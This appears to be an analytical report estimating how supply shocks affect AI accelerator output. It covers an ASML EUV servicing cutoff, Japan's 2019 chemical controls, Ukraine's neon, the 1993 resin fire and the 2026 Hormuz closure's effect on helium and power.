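K0 is EUV capacity at the time of the cutoff, t is the number of years since then, and d is the decay rate. The decay rates below are assumptions.

| Decay rate d | Capacity left after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time until half is gone |
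|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 95% | 90% | 82% | 6.9 years |
| 20% a year | 90% | 82% | 67% | 3.5 years |
| 40% a year | 82% | 67% | 45% | 1.7 years |

AI companies would not feel the loss at first if they could take capacity from makers of phones, PCs and other products. Suppose AI uses a share s of EUV capacity when the cutoff starts, and its need grows at a rate g. Its need after t years is s × K0 × e^(gt). It runs out of capacity to take when this equals everything that is left:

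s × K0 × e^(gt) = K0 × e^(−dt)

Dividing by K0 and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(1/s) ÷ (g + d)

If AI starts with half of EUV capacity and its need doubles every year (g = 0.69) while capacity decays at 20 percent a year, then t = 0.69 ÷ 0.89, or about nine months. The table gives t for other values, with g still at 0.69.

| AI's share at the start | No decay | d = 10% | d = 20% | d = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
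| 25% | 24 months | 21 months | 19 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 11 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 5 months | 4 months | 4 months | 3 months |

The estimated loss depends much more on AI's share of EUV capacity than on the decay rate. In 2026 that share was probably between a quarter and a half. If all the chips were Rubin, the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected American data centres to add would occupy about 68 EUV machines, roughly a quarter of the total. Data centres in other countries would occupy more.

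The first column, with no decay, describes a stop to new machines alone. Nine months is a misleading measure of the damage from a servicing cutoff because AI would run into a limit fairly soon anyway. With normal deliveries, capacity grows by about a quarter each year, or n = 0.23 as a continuous rate. Replacing d with −n in the formula gives 18 months for an AI share of one half, so the cutoff brings the limit forward by nine months.

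Comparing AI chip output with and without the shock is more useful for a forecast. This illustration keeps the same assumptions and sets initial AI chip output to 1.

| Case | AI output after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deliveries and servicing | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| No new machines | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| No new machines and no servicing, d = 20% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Cutting off both deliveries and servicing causes a loss of 18 percent after one year and about 58 percent after two. If ASML only stops deliveries, the two-year loss is 37 percent. The table assumes that a new machine is productive from the day it arrives. In reality, the loss from missing deliveries would come a year or so later, while the loss from missing service would start much sooner.

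### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all EUV machines as one pool, although a machine in Samsung's DRAM fab cannot print TSMC's logic wafers. Even within TSMC, a fab needs new masks before a line can switch from phone chips to accelerators, and the accelerator must already be designed for that process. AI would therefore reach a limit before it used all EUV capacity. If that limit is a share m, the formula becomes t = ln(m/s) ÷ (g + d). With m at 80 percent and the other values as in the main example, t falls from nine months to about six.

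Other omissions lengthen the time. The production lag delays the fall in accelerator shipments by up to 16 weeks. Fabs and ASML's local offices also hold spare parts. If these keep every machine running for a time T before decay begins, then, as long as T is shorter than t,

t = (ln(1/s) + d × T) ÷ (g + d)

Three months of spare parts would delay the shortage in the main example by less than a month, because the shortage comes mostly from growth in AI's own demand. Spare parts matter more if EUV capacity decays quickly.

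Owners could also take parts from some machines to keep others running, and engineers could redesign a process to use fewer EUV passes. A constant rate of decay would not represent either response well, because early losses would probably be small and capacity would drop more sharply once the usable parts ran out.

### Evidence on the rate of decay

ASML says that about 95 percent of the machines it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, still run. But these machines have been serviced. ASML has spent about a decade redesigning PAS 5500 electronics that suppliers no longer make, partly because the engineers who understood the old parts are retiring. The figures show that few machines go out of use while someone keeps making parts, but they can't be used to estimate how many would if production of parts stopped.

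Customers paid ASML €8.2 billion for service and upgrades in 2025, a third as much as they paid for new systems. ASML warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire other firms. That is easier for older DUV machines than for EUV machines, because many EUV parts have only one maker. Tin from the light source dirties the mirror that collects the light, so an EUV machine needs regular cleaning and replacement parts to maintain its speed.

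For these reasons, 40 percent may be far too low for a complete cutoff of parts and engineers. If half of all machines stopped within six months, d would be about 1.4, and in the main example AI would run out of capacity in four months instead of nine.

Restrictions on China are the closest thing to a real test of a cutoff. In October 2022 the US government barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production there, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned not to renew some of ASML's licences to service machines and supply spare parts in China. ASML still says export controls could limit its service revenue.

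Chinese fabs kept producing under partial restrictions, which suggests that capacity decays slowly in those conditions. All of China's 7- and 14-nanometre capacity uses ASML's DUV machines, according to Patel, and Huawei's Ascend accelerators depend on that capacity. The fabs' continued production is weak evidence about a full cutoff, because ASML kept doing business in China and expected the country to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. It is weaker still as evidence about EUV, because export controls have kept those machines out of China.

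The loss of capacity could also be immediate. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable its machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. A forecaster should count that possibility as part of the loss of Taiwan, not as a separate shock.

Outside a war, a long servicing cutoff at TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix seems very unlikely, since the Dutch government has no obvious reason to impose one on them. A cyberattack or travel ban that kept ASML's engineers away for a month is more plausible. Even with d at 40 percent, capacity would be only about 3 percent lower by the end of that month, and the total loss over the month would be about 0.1 percent of a year's output.

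### Falling back on older processes

If EUV capacity ran short, designers could make accelerators on older processes that use DUV light and multiple patterning, as Dwarkesh Patel argued in his interview with Dylan Patel. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does about 312 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, and the newer B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion. Better design explains some of that threefold gap, so using the older process might reduce computing power per wafer by only half. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that using the world's 7-nanometre fabs could add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

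Dylan Patel replied that the gap is larger than raw calculation speed suggests. Large models run across many chips, and data move much more slowly between chips than within one, so splitting a model across a larger number of weaker chips wastes time. In his example, Nvidia's Blackwell performed about 20 times better than its predecessor, the H100, on two large Chinese models at 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second, although its calculation speed is only two or three times higher.

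That example partly supports the other side, because the H100 and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process. The difference comes from networking and system design, some of which a new 7-nanometre accelerator could copy. Patel accepts that some of these improvements would carry over, but says some of Rubin's would not.

The guess of 50 to 100 gigawatts still looks too high. Dwarkesh Patel assumed about 150,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometre capacity, or 1.8 million a year. At Rubin's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would make 33 gigawatts if each wafer provided as much computing power as a 3-nanometre one. If each provided half as much, the output would be equivalent to about 16 gigawatts of Rubin, and if each provided a tenth, about 3. These estimates assume that the fabs' other customers give up all their capacity and that memory and packaging are available for the extra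 chips.

Falling back to the older process could replace a good part of one year's output at the 2026 level but would do little to raise a ceiling near 200 gigawatts. It would also be slow, because Nvidia and the other designers would first need a new chip for that process. A forecaster should give it no weight in the first year after a cutoff.

Memory makers could adapt to a cutoff more easily than logic makers, because DRAM needs far fewer EUV passes per wafer. Micron, for example, built its HBM4 from DRAM that it prints without EUV. But returning to multiple patterning would add process steps to each wafer, and it would free EUV machines only for the memory makers' own use.

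Whether any of this works depends on what caused the cutoff. A failure in EUV mirrors or light sources would not affect DUV production, and ASML planned to make about 130 immersion machines, its most advanced DUV type, in 2026. A shutdown of all of ASML would also stop its DUV production and servicing. Canon and Nikon make DUV machines too, but could not quickly replace ASML.

China is unlikely to fill the gap before 2030. Patel expects it to have entirely Chinese DUV machines by then, and guesses that it might make about 100 a year, against the hundreds that ASML makes now. China may also have working EUV machines by then, but probably not many. ASML needed five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine to mass production.

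## What Japan's 2019 export controls and the 2022 neon shortage show about materials

Chip factories use gases and chemicals every day, but they can store many of them, so if they lose a supplier they can keep producing until stocks run out. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chemicals to South Korea, and in 2022 the war in Ukraine shut the plants that purified about half of the chip industry's neon. Neither event seems to have reduced world chip output by much.

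### Japan's controls on three chemicals

On 1 July 2019 the Japanese government announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. The rule took effect three days later. Officials cited national security, but the decision followed a Korean court ruling that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them in the 1940s.

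The three materials were photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines expose; hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to strip away layers and clean wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, a tough plastic used mainly in flexible screens. The controls were narrower than many feared. The Korea Times (2019) reported an investment bank's view that the photoresist rules applied only to EUV grades, which mainstream memory chips did not yet need. That left hydrogen fluoride as the main worry for memory makers.

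Estimates of South Korean chipmakers' stocks of the restricted materials varied widely. AnandTech's *LG Display & SK Hynix Looking to Diversify Industrial Suppliers* said that companies usually kept one to two months' stock, because the chemicals are toxic and hard to store, and that a licence could take up to three months. TrendForce, cited in Evertiq (2019), estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix had about two and a half months' stock. StorageNewsletter relayed reports ranging from one month to four. On the lowest estimates, fabs would have run out of hydrogen fluoride before the first licence arrived.

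### Imports fell but chip output did not

In *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, Kim (2024) used Korean customs records to track each material. The last two columns below are indexed so that average monthly imports from Japan before the controls equal 100.

| Material | Japan's share of Korean imports before the controls | Imports from Japan, July 2019 | Average, July 2019 to December 2020 |
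|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 94% | 192 | 110 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | 109 | 83 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 43% | 17 | 12 |

Korean firms nearly doubled their photoresist purchases in the month of the announcement. They then bought much less for about six months, presumably while they used up the extra stock. They did the opposite with hydrogen fluoride and moved to other suppliers. Kim reports that Japan did not refuse exports of any of the three materials and attributes the changes to uncertainty and paperwork.

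That explanation probably leaves out some delay in the first weeks. Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea fell 83.7 percent by volume between June and July, to 479 tonnes (The Japan Times, 2019). Japan began approving sales of hydrogen fluoride and photoresist in August, according to *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019), a paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission (USITC), so some of July's missing shipments were probably waiting for a licence. But delay cannot explain why imports stayed low for the next year and a half.

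Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, tested whether the controls caused the fall. They compared Japan's exports of the three materials to Korea with its exports to other countries and its exports of other products, before and after July 2019. The value of hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea fell by 87.9 percent relative to this comparison group, while exports of the other two materials did not fall. The quantity of hydrogen fluoride fell by 97.5 percent, so the price per kilogram of the remaining exports rose almost fivefold. Korean buyers may have kept buying the purest grades and replaced the rest.

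Korean chip output did not fall. In the first quarter under the controls, SK hynix (2019) shipped 23 percent more DRAM, measured in bits, than in the quarter before. Some of the increase could have come from stocks of finished chips, and Evertiq's *Demand for preemptive 3Q19 DRAM shipment rises* (2019) attributes part of the industry's growth to shipments brought forward to avoid American tariffs. Annual production figures are better evidence, and official statistics in Asia Economy show that South Korea's semiconductor production grew 23.9 percent in 2020, with the controls still in force. Makioka and Zhang also found no visible change in Korea's chip exports.

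Memory prices showed no sign of a shortage either. DRAM contract prices fell by more than 10 percent in July 2019, according to I-Connect007's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways*, and SK hynix described prices as weak for the whole quarter.

The controls may have slowed investment instead. Makioka and Zhang estimate that Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 55 percent relative to a comparison group, and suggest that firms without a secure supply of chemicals had less use for new machines. But memory makers had another reason to buy fewer machines in 2019, because their sales had dropped by more than 30 percent. Korea's equipment imports from the Netherlands had recovered by 2021.

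### Where the replacements came from

Korean firms replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride with domestic supply. Lee, in *[One Year After Japan's Export Restrictions] No Major Damage Reported*, names Soulbrain and Ram Technology as the Korean firms that succeeded in mass production. Kim's figures imply that the value of Korea's total imports of the chemical fell by about half, so domestic producers probably filled a large gap. Imports from the United States and Taiwan rose, but some of the American supply may have come from Japan, since Japan's exports to the United States nearly doubled.

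Photoresist was harder to replace. Samsung bought six to ten months' worth from a Belgian supplier owned by the Japanese company JSR. A forecaster who saw only Japan's falling share of Korean imports would overestimate how far Korea had diversified away from Japanese companies.

Customs figures can mislead about hydrogen fluoride too. Japan's 43 percent share of Korean imports combines crude and purified grades. Goodman and colleagues explain that Chinese hydrogen fluoride was too crude for advanced chips and Japanese firms specialised in purifying it. TrendForce put Japan's share of the world market at 60 to 70 percent, which is a better guide to what Korean fabs stood to lose.

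Japan removed the controls in stages. It allowed longer-term licences for some photoresist in December 2019 and returned all three materials to bulk licences on 23 March 2023, according to METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023). South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Japan restored South Korea to its list of preferred trading partners on 21 July 2023 (Baker McKenzie, 2023).

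Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan recovered slowly. They were 86 percent lower in 2020 than in 2018, then grew 34 percent in 2021, according to Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*. That still left them about 81 percent below their 2018 level.

### Ukraine's neon

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines get their light from excimer lasers. In the 193-nanometre type, an electric pulse briefly joins argon and fluorine atoms, which emit the light as they separate. Neon makes up most of the gas in the laser and helps pass energy from the pulse to the other gases without reacting itself. The mixture becomes contaminated with use, so fabs have to refresh it regularly. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines do not use these lasers, but even the most advanced chips need many layers made with DUV.

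About 70 percent of the world's neon goes into these lasers, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry. Air contains very little neon, so producers collect it as a by-product at the large plants that separate oxygen from air for steelmaking. Specialist firms then purify it to 99.999 percent.

Two Ukrainian purifiers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odessa, made 45 to 54 percent of the world's chip-grade neon. TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022) reported that both had stopped work by 11 March 2022. The chip industry used only about 540 tonnes of neon a year. SPIE, a society for optics and photonics, puts the two firms' combined output at 25,000 to 35,000 cubic metres a month, or 270 to 380 tonnes a year. That is 50 to 70 percent of the chip industry's use, slightly above the reported share, possibly because some of the neon went to other users.

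The 2022 shortage was the second neon scare in eight years. Ukraine supplied about 70 percent of chipmakers' neon in 2014, and prices reportedly rose more than 600 percent after Russia occupied Crimea, according to USITC. Chipmakers paid the higher prices and recycled as much of the gas as they could, Goodman and colleagues say. By 2022 chipmakers were somewhat less dependent on Ukraine and had good reason to keep more neon in stock.

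PC Gamer's *Major chipmakers could weather neon shortages as result of war in Ukraine* put major chipmakers' neon stocks at two months or more, while other press estimates ranged from one month to a year. Taiwan's government said its chipmakers had safety stocks. Intel, GlobalFoundries and Micron said they had several suppliers and neon stored at their fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine Halts Output of Neon Gas, Chip Production at Risk*.

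Other purifiers raised output as prices climbed, but by one industry estimate a newcomer would need nine months to two years to reach full production. Russia, another large producer, restricted its exports of these gases in mid-2022.

No large chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of neon. This is weaker evidence than the Korean production figures, because it doesn't rule out small losses, and chipmakers rarely explain minor cuts in output.

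### The 1993 resin fire

The best example of prices reacting to a shortage that never came is a 1993 accident. On 4 July, an explosion and fire stopped Sumitomo Chemical's plant in Niihama, Japan, which made about 60 percent of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in the plastic casings of most chips. Tech Monitor reported that chipmakers had enough resin for one or two months and that Sumitomo expected repairs to take at least six months.

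Distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte memory module that had cost $33 about a week earlier. The same trade paper, Tech Monitor, judged the increase to be mostly panic, because other resin makers had been running well below capacity. Large computer makers also had plenty of memory in stock, while small firms that built a few dozen machines a day were exposed.

Sumitomo restarted the plant in about five months. The Semiconductor Industry Association then announced that the danger of a shortage had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. Memory prices had doubled because buyers expected a shortage, so a price spike after a disruption is poor evidence that factories have lost output.

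### A rule for lag and duration

These cases suggest a simple way to put a material shock into a forecast. Let s be the share of supply lost, T the number of weeks until supply recovers, and B the buffer stock, measured in weeks of normal use. If nobody finds a replacement, then:

- the stock lasts B ÷ s weeks
- output lost = s × T − B, in weeks of normal output, or zero if this is negative

Suppose a fab loses half its neon supply and has enough in stock for nine weeks of normal use. It draws on the stock at half the normal rate, so the stock lasts 18 weeks. If supply recovers after 26 weeks, the fab runs at half speed for the last eight and loses four weeks of output.

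The table shows how much a forecaster would overestimate the loss by leaving out stocks. As before, the fab is assumed to lose half its supply and to hold nine weeks' worth in stock.

| Length of the cut | Loss if stocks are ignored | Loss with nine weeks of stock |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 4 weeks of output | None |
| 16 weeks | 8 weeks | None |
| 26 weeks | 13 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 26 weeks | 17 weeks |

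Ignoring stocks distorts loss estimates most for short disruptions. For a two-month cut, none of the estimated loss would occur. For a year-long cut, the estimate would be about 50 percent too high.

The three scares roughly test the rule. The inputs below are midpoints or typical values from the reports above. The 2019 duration is the longest licence review people feared, and the neon duration is the shortest estimate of the time needed to start new production.

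| Case | s | T | B | Loss without stocks | Loss with stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | 65% | 13 weeks | 11 weeks | 8.5 weeks | None |
| Neon, 2022 | 50% | 39 weeks | 9 weeks | 19.5 weeks | 10.5 weeks |
| Epoxy resin, 1993 | 60% | 20 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 12 weeks | 5.5 weeks |

The rule gives the right answer for hydrogen fluoride, although with only one month of stock it would have predicted a loss of about four weeks. For neon and resin, it predicts large losses that did not happen. Stocks may have been bigger than reported, but other suppliers and recycling probably also helped.

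The rule can include this as another term, e, which is the extra supply and savings as a share of normal use, averaged over the disruption. The net shortfall is then s − e, and the loss is (s − e) × T − B. The loss is zero if e is at least 27 percent for neon, and about the same for resin. In both cases, replacements and savings would have had to cover roughly half of the lost supply to avoid a loss.

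If several firms make a material and some have spare capacity, a forecaster could therefore start by assuming that the industry replaces half of the lost supply. If only one firm makes an approved grade, the replaced share, e, should be close to zero for the first few months.

Kim's model can also help in choosing e. It lets a firm stockpile a Japanese input or switch to another source, and Kim used it to simulate controls on twelve more chemicals. In the simulations, firms mostly stockpiled when Japan supplied more than 70 percent of Korean imports, did some of each when it supplied 50 to 70 percent, and switched quickly when it supplied less than 50 percent.

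The thresholds are approximate. Fluorinated polyimide, at 45 percent, should have belonged to the last group, but firms stockpiled it slightly at first and then switched gradually. The thresholds also describe how firms buy, not how much output they lose. They are still a reasonable basis for using a low e when one country supplies more than 70 percent of a material.

The production lag adds to the time the stock lasts. Fabs use gases and etching chemicals throughout production, so a shortage holds up nearly finished wafers as well as new ones. The lag is therefore roughly 10 to 16 weeks for logic and somewhat more than 8 for memory. Output stays down for T minus the time the stock lasts.

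A hypothetical cutoff of EUV photoresist illustrates how much these choices matter. The example assumes that Japan stops selling the resist to South Korea and that both Korean memory makers need it for all their HBM. It also assumes that they lose 90 percent of their supply, replace none of it, and hold 11 weeks of stock. Korean firms make 80 percent of HBM, which is the limiting part.

| Length of the embargo | Share of a year's accelerators lost, ignoring stocks | With stocks |
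|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 18% | 1% |
| 26 weeks | 36% | 19% |

In the longer embargo, Korean fabs would run short after about 12 weeks and accelerator shipments would fall at least 8 weeks after that.

### How far the three cases can be trusted

The 2019 controls delayed shipments but didn't stop them, since Japan kept granting licences. An embargo of several months would have strained stocks much more, and it would do more damage today than in 2019. The photoresist controls hardly affected memory production then, but Samsung and SK Hynix now use EUV for advanced DRAM, and photoresist was the chemical that Korean firms found hardest to replace.

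Other conditions also helped. Neon buyers had the warning of 2014, and photoresist buyers could stock up as soon as Japan announced the controls. In 1993 the rival resin makers had idle plants. Korea bought only about $70 million of hydrogen fluoride from Japan in 2018, so chipmakers could easily afford several times the price.

Some materials are hard to store. Liquid helium gradually boils away in its containers, so buyers could not hold months of stock to draw on when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut supply in 2026.

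The same pattern appeared in August 2025, when a fire stopped a Japanese plant that made nitrogen trifluoride, a gas that fabs use to clean their equipment. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the memory maker Kioxia expected no immediate effect on production because it had stocks and other suppliers.

A specialised part can be much harder to replace than a chemical. Goodman and colleagues say that after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, carmakers needed several months to find other sources for the processors Renesas had made for them, and lost vehicle production in the meantime. A material made to one customer's specification could cause the same problem.

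Finding a replacement can also create a new weak point. Borecraft's industry blog post *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China* (2026) reports that Korea's hydrogen fluoride suppliers now get about 90 percent of their raw material from China, and that the Chinese price rose about 40 percent between January and May 2026. The figures need better confirmation, but they suggest that the next supply scare could start in China.

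A short run of near misses is weak evidence about how often a serious loss will occur. The five materials scares of 1993, 2014, 2019, 2022 and 2025 caused no known large loss of chips. If each had a 45 percent chance of causing a serious loss, all five would still pass without one about 5 percent of the time.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a less extreme estimate. It adds two imaginary scares to the record, one with a serious loss and one without, which makes the chance of a serious loss at the next scare one in seven, or about 14 percent. If a serious loss meant five weeks of output, the expected loss from each scare would be about 0.7 weeks, or 1.4 percent of a year's output. Both calculations assume that the scares were similar and independent, and the industry's lack of spare capacity in 2026 is a reason to use a somewhat higher estimate.

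## What the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz did to helium and power for chip factories

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea lost their main source of helium, and the price of natural gas, which generates much of their electricity, jumped. Accelerator makers were already short of memory and packaging, so the closure is a better test of a compute forecast than the Japanese and Ukrainian cases. By early December the closure had lasted nine months, and no large chipmaker is known to have lost wafers to it.

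### What helium does in a fab

Fabs have no good substitute for helium, which conducts heat well and reacts with almost nothing. In many chipmaking tools the wafer sits in a near vacuum, which carries away little heat, so the tool feeds helium behind the wafer to transfer heat to a cooled plate. Fabs also use helium to find leaks and to keep equipment free of contamination. According to 张, the president of the chipmaker Polar says 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a fab use helium.

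Helium turns liquid only at about −269°C, and suppliers ship it in insulated containers that lose roughly 1 percent a day, according to Technical Review Middle East. This shortens the life of a stock. If a fab holds B days of normal use, loses a share s of its supply and lets 1 percent of the remaining stock escape each day, then

days the stock lasts = 100 × ln(1 + 0.01 × B ÷ s)

Boil-off makes a large helium stock expensive but still possible. A 90-day stock covering a 65 percent loss of supply would last 87 days, compared with 138 if nothing escaped. This estimate is pessimistic, because fabs use helium as a gas and can pipe some of what boils off into their own supply. Gas companies also keep helium in underground caverns.

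### How much supply the closure removed

Qatar separates helium from natural gas at Ras Laffan, the same complex that makes its liquefied natural gas (LNG), so a halt in one stops the other. Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan on the first day of the war, and the state company QatarEnergy stopped production two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. The shutdown removed about a third of the world's helium supply. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's LNG trade also passed through the Strait of Hormuz.

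Asian chipmakers depended on Qatar for helium more than the world as a whole did. South Korea had been getting about 65 percent of its helium there. Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). About 200 special helium containers were stuck in the strait, and Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* warned that moving and refilling them could take months.

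The helium market had a surplus when the war began. Fortune (2026), citing the ratings agency Moody's, put 2025 supply at about 184 million cubic metres and demand at about 170 million. Producers had also built storage, including a cavern in Beaumont, Texas, that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres.

### Epoch AI's forecast

*What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (Epoch AI, 10 April 2026) rated the risk to Asian fabs as low even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. The writer based this mainly on profit margins and disclaimed expertise in war, oil or gas.

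TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 8 percent of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price of about 11 US cents per kilowatt-hour, this cost roughly $3 billion. Epoch AI puts the cost at under 3 percent of TSMC's revenue. It was slightly over 3 percent of that year's revenue of about $90 billion, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. With an operating margin of 50 percent and no price rises for customers, TSMC would still make a profit until electricity cost about 16 times as much, compared with Epoch AI's threshold of "well over ten-fold".

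Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70 percent by then. Epoch AI cited an estimate from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies that a year-long closure could nearly quadruple European gas prices. If TSMC's electricity price also quadrupled, its electricity bill would be about 13 percent of revenue, based on the 2024 ratio of electricity cost to revenue.

A physical shortage of gas would be more dangerous than high prices. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas, and in a shortage their governments might have to ration power. Epoch AI expected them to cut off other industries before chip fabs, and thought the US government might help get LNG to Taiwan. Both are untested judgements about politics.

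Epoch AI made a similar argument about helium. Experts interviewed by the New York Times believed chipmakers could outbid other users, and South Korea said its reserves would last through June. A rough calculation of how much those other users would have had to give up assumes demand at the 2025 level and that chipmakers use 24 percent of the world's helium, a figure Epoch AI quotes.

| Illustrative case | World supply, million cubic metres a year | Shortfall against demand | Cut for other users if chipmakers get all they need |
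|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 184 | None | None |
| A third of supply lost, nothing replaced | 123 | 28% | 37% |
| A third lost, half of that replaced | 153 | 10% | 13% |

Even in the second case, the remaining supply is three times what chipmakers use. The third case is close to the view of helium consultant Phil Kornbluth, who said in April that other sources could eventually replace more than half of the lost supply (Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026)).

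Epoch AI was more worried about data centres and investment than about fabs. It thought higher power costs might lead to some planned data centres in Europe and Asia being cancelled, and that a large, lasting energy shock there could be at least moderately important in slowing AI investment worldwide. It also thought Gulf states might invest less in AI. Epoch AI called their funding significant but not critical, since it came to tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI capital spending could soon pass $1 trillion.

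### Nine months of disrupted shipping

Epoch AI's condition, a long closure, was met. Washington and Tehran agreed a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, but normal traffic never returned. MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low* (2026) reports that the ship-tracking firm Kpler counted only two commodity vessels, both tankers, on 24 August, the lowest daily count since early May. The National's *Hormuz traffic hits lowest level in two months as tanker attacks surge* (2026) gives seven vessels on 6 October as the lowest count since 23 July. Because the August count was lower, both reports can be right only if Kpler later raised it, which is plausible because many ships switch off their transponders in the strait.

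EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reports that crossings by ships with transponders on had fallen to 6 percent of the prewar level by early December, or about eight a day. Oil volumes suggest a less complete closure. The tracking firm Vortexa estimated the flow at 6 to 7 million barrels a day in late August, about a third of the prewar level, and gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026) reports that tanker traffic grew in November.

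Qatar restarted some helium and LNG production in the second half of the year, but shipments stayed far below normal, and it has said that full recovery will take at least three years. Most of the loss, however, came from the shutdown and the blocked strait. The March strikes alone cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14 percent, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* (2026, consulted as a repost on a shareholders' forum). That is about 5 percent of world supply, less than the prewar surplus. If shipping had reopened fully in April, the world would probably have had enough helium by the end of the year.

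### Prices and rationing

Spot helium prices rose 40 to 100 percent within weeks, according to TrendForce. By mid-October they had tripled, to between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, and analysts thought they could pass the previous peak of more than $2,000. Contract customers seem to have faced smaller increases. The gas supplier Nippon Sanso raised its Japanese helium prices by just over 30 percent from July (Chiang 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*).

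Even at these prices, chipmakers' spending on helium is tiny beside their revenue. If chipmakers use 41 million cubic metres a year, paying $1,200 per thousand cubic feet for all of it would cost the whole industry about $1.7 billion a year. SK Hynix alone had revenue of about $79 billion in the third quarter.

Suppliers did not ration helium by price alone. The American supplier Airgas declared force majeure, a legal release from its contracts, and told one customer that it would deliver at most half the usual amount. Kornbluth told Fortune (2026) in March that suppliers allocate helium by importance in a shortage and treat chipmaking as critical. This protects chipmakers even when they don't bid the most, but it presumably also protects hospitals that need liquid helium for MRI scanners.

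Little public evidence exists on how hospitals fared, so it is unclear whether they gave up helium to chip fabs. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) reported in October that the shortage was affecting a range of industries. A fair guess is that the uses easiest to postpone were cut the most.

China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026). The United States exported 70 percent more helium than before the war, with some suppliers drawing on underground reserves.

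### What happened to chip output

In April, TSMC told investors that it had safety stock and several helium suppliers in different regions, and expected no near-term effect on its operations (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). Taiwan's government had secured enough LNG through at least May. TSMC warned that some gases and chemicals would cost more. Three months later, managers did not mention helium or energy supply in their prepared remarks (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)).

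TSMC's results since then leave little room for a large loss:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue forecast | Actual revenue | Gross margin forecast | Actual gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $39.0–40.2bn | $40.2bn | 65.5–67.5% | 67.7% |
| Third | $44.6–45.8bn | $46.7bn | 65–67% | 66.4% |

TSMC made both forecasts after the war began, so beating them does not prove that the war had no effect. But it also raised its growth forecast for the year from above 30 percent in April to about 44 percent in October. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the third-quarter fall in margin to the new 2-nanometre process, as TSMC had predicted in July.

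Recycling also helped. Hutcheson (2026), an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, says in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. A fab that raises its recovery rate from 80 to 90 percent halves the amount it has to buy. Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on chip sales or production. The clearest cost was at GlobalFoundries, an American maker of less advanced chips, which expected to lose about half a percentage point of margin in each remaining quarter of 2026.

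South Korea was a harder test because its helium reserves were due to run out. SK hynix's executives said on 23 April that the shortage had little effect because they had found more suppliers, according to Oninvest's *Key supplier Nvidia quintuples profits despite war and raw material shortages*. Both SK hynix and Samsung signed long-term helium contracts. If they had failed to replace Qatar's helium, the damage should have appeared from July. Instead, SK hynix (2026) reported record revenue of 104.6 trillion won for July to September, and Samsung also had a record quarter.

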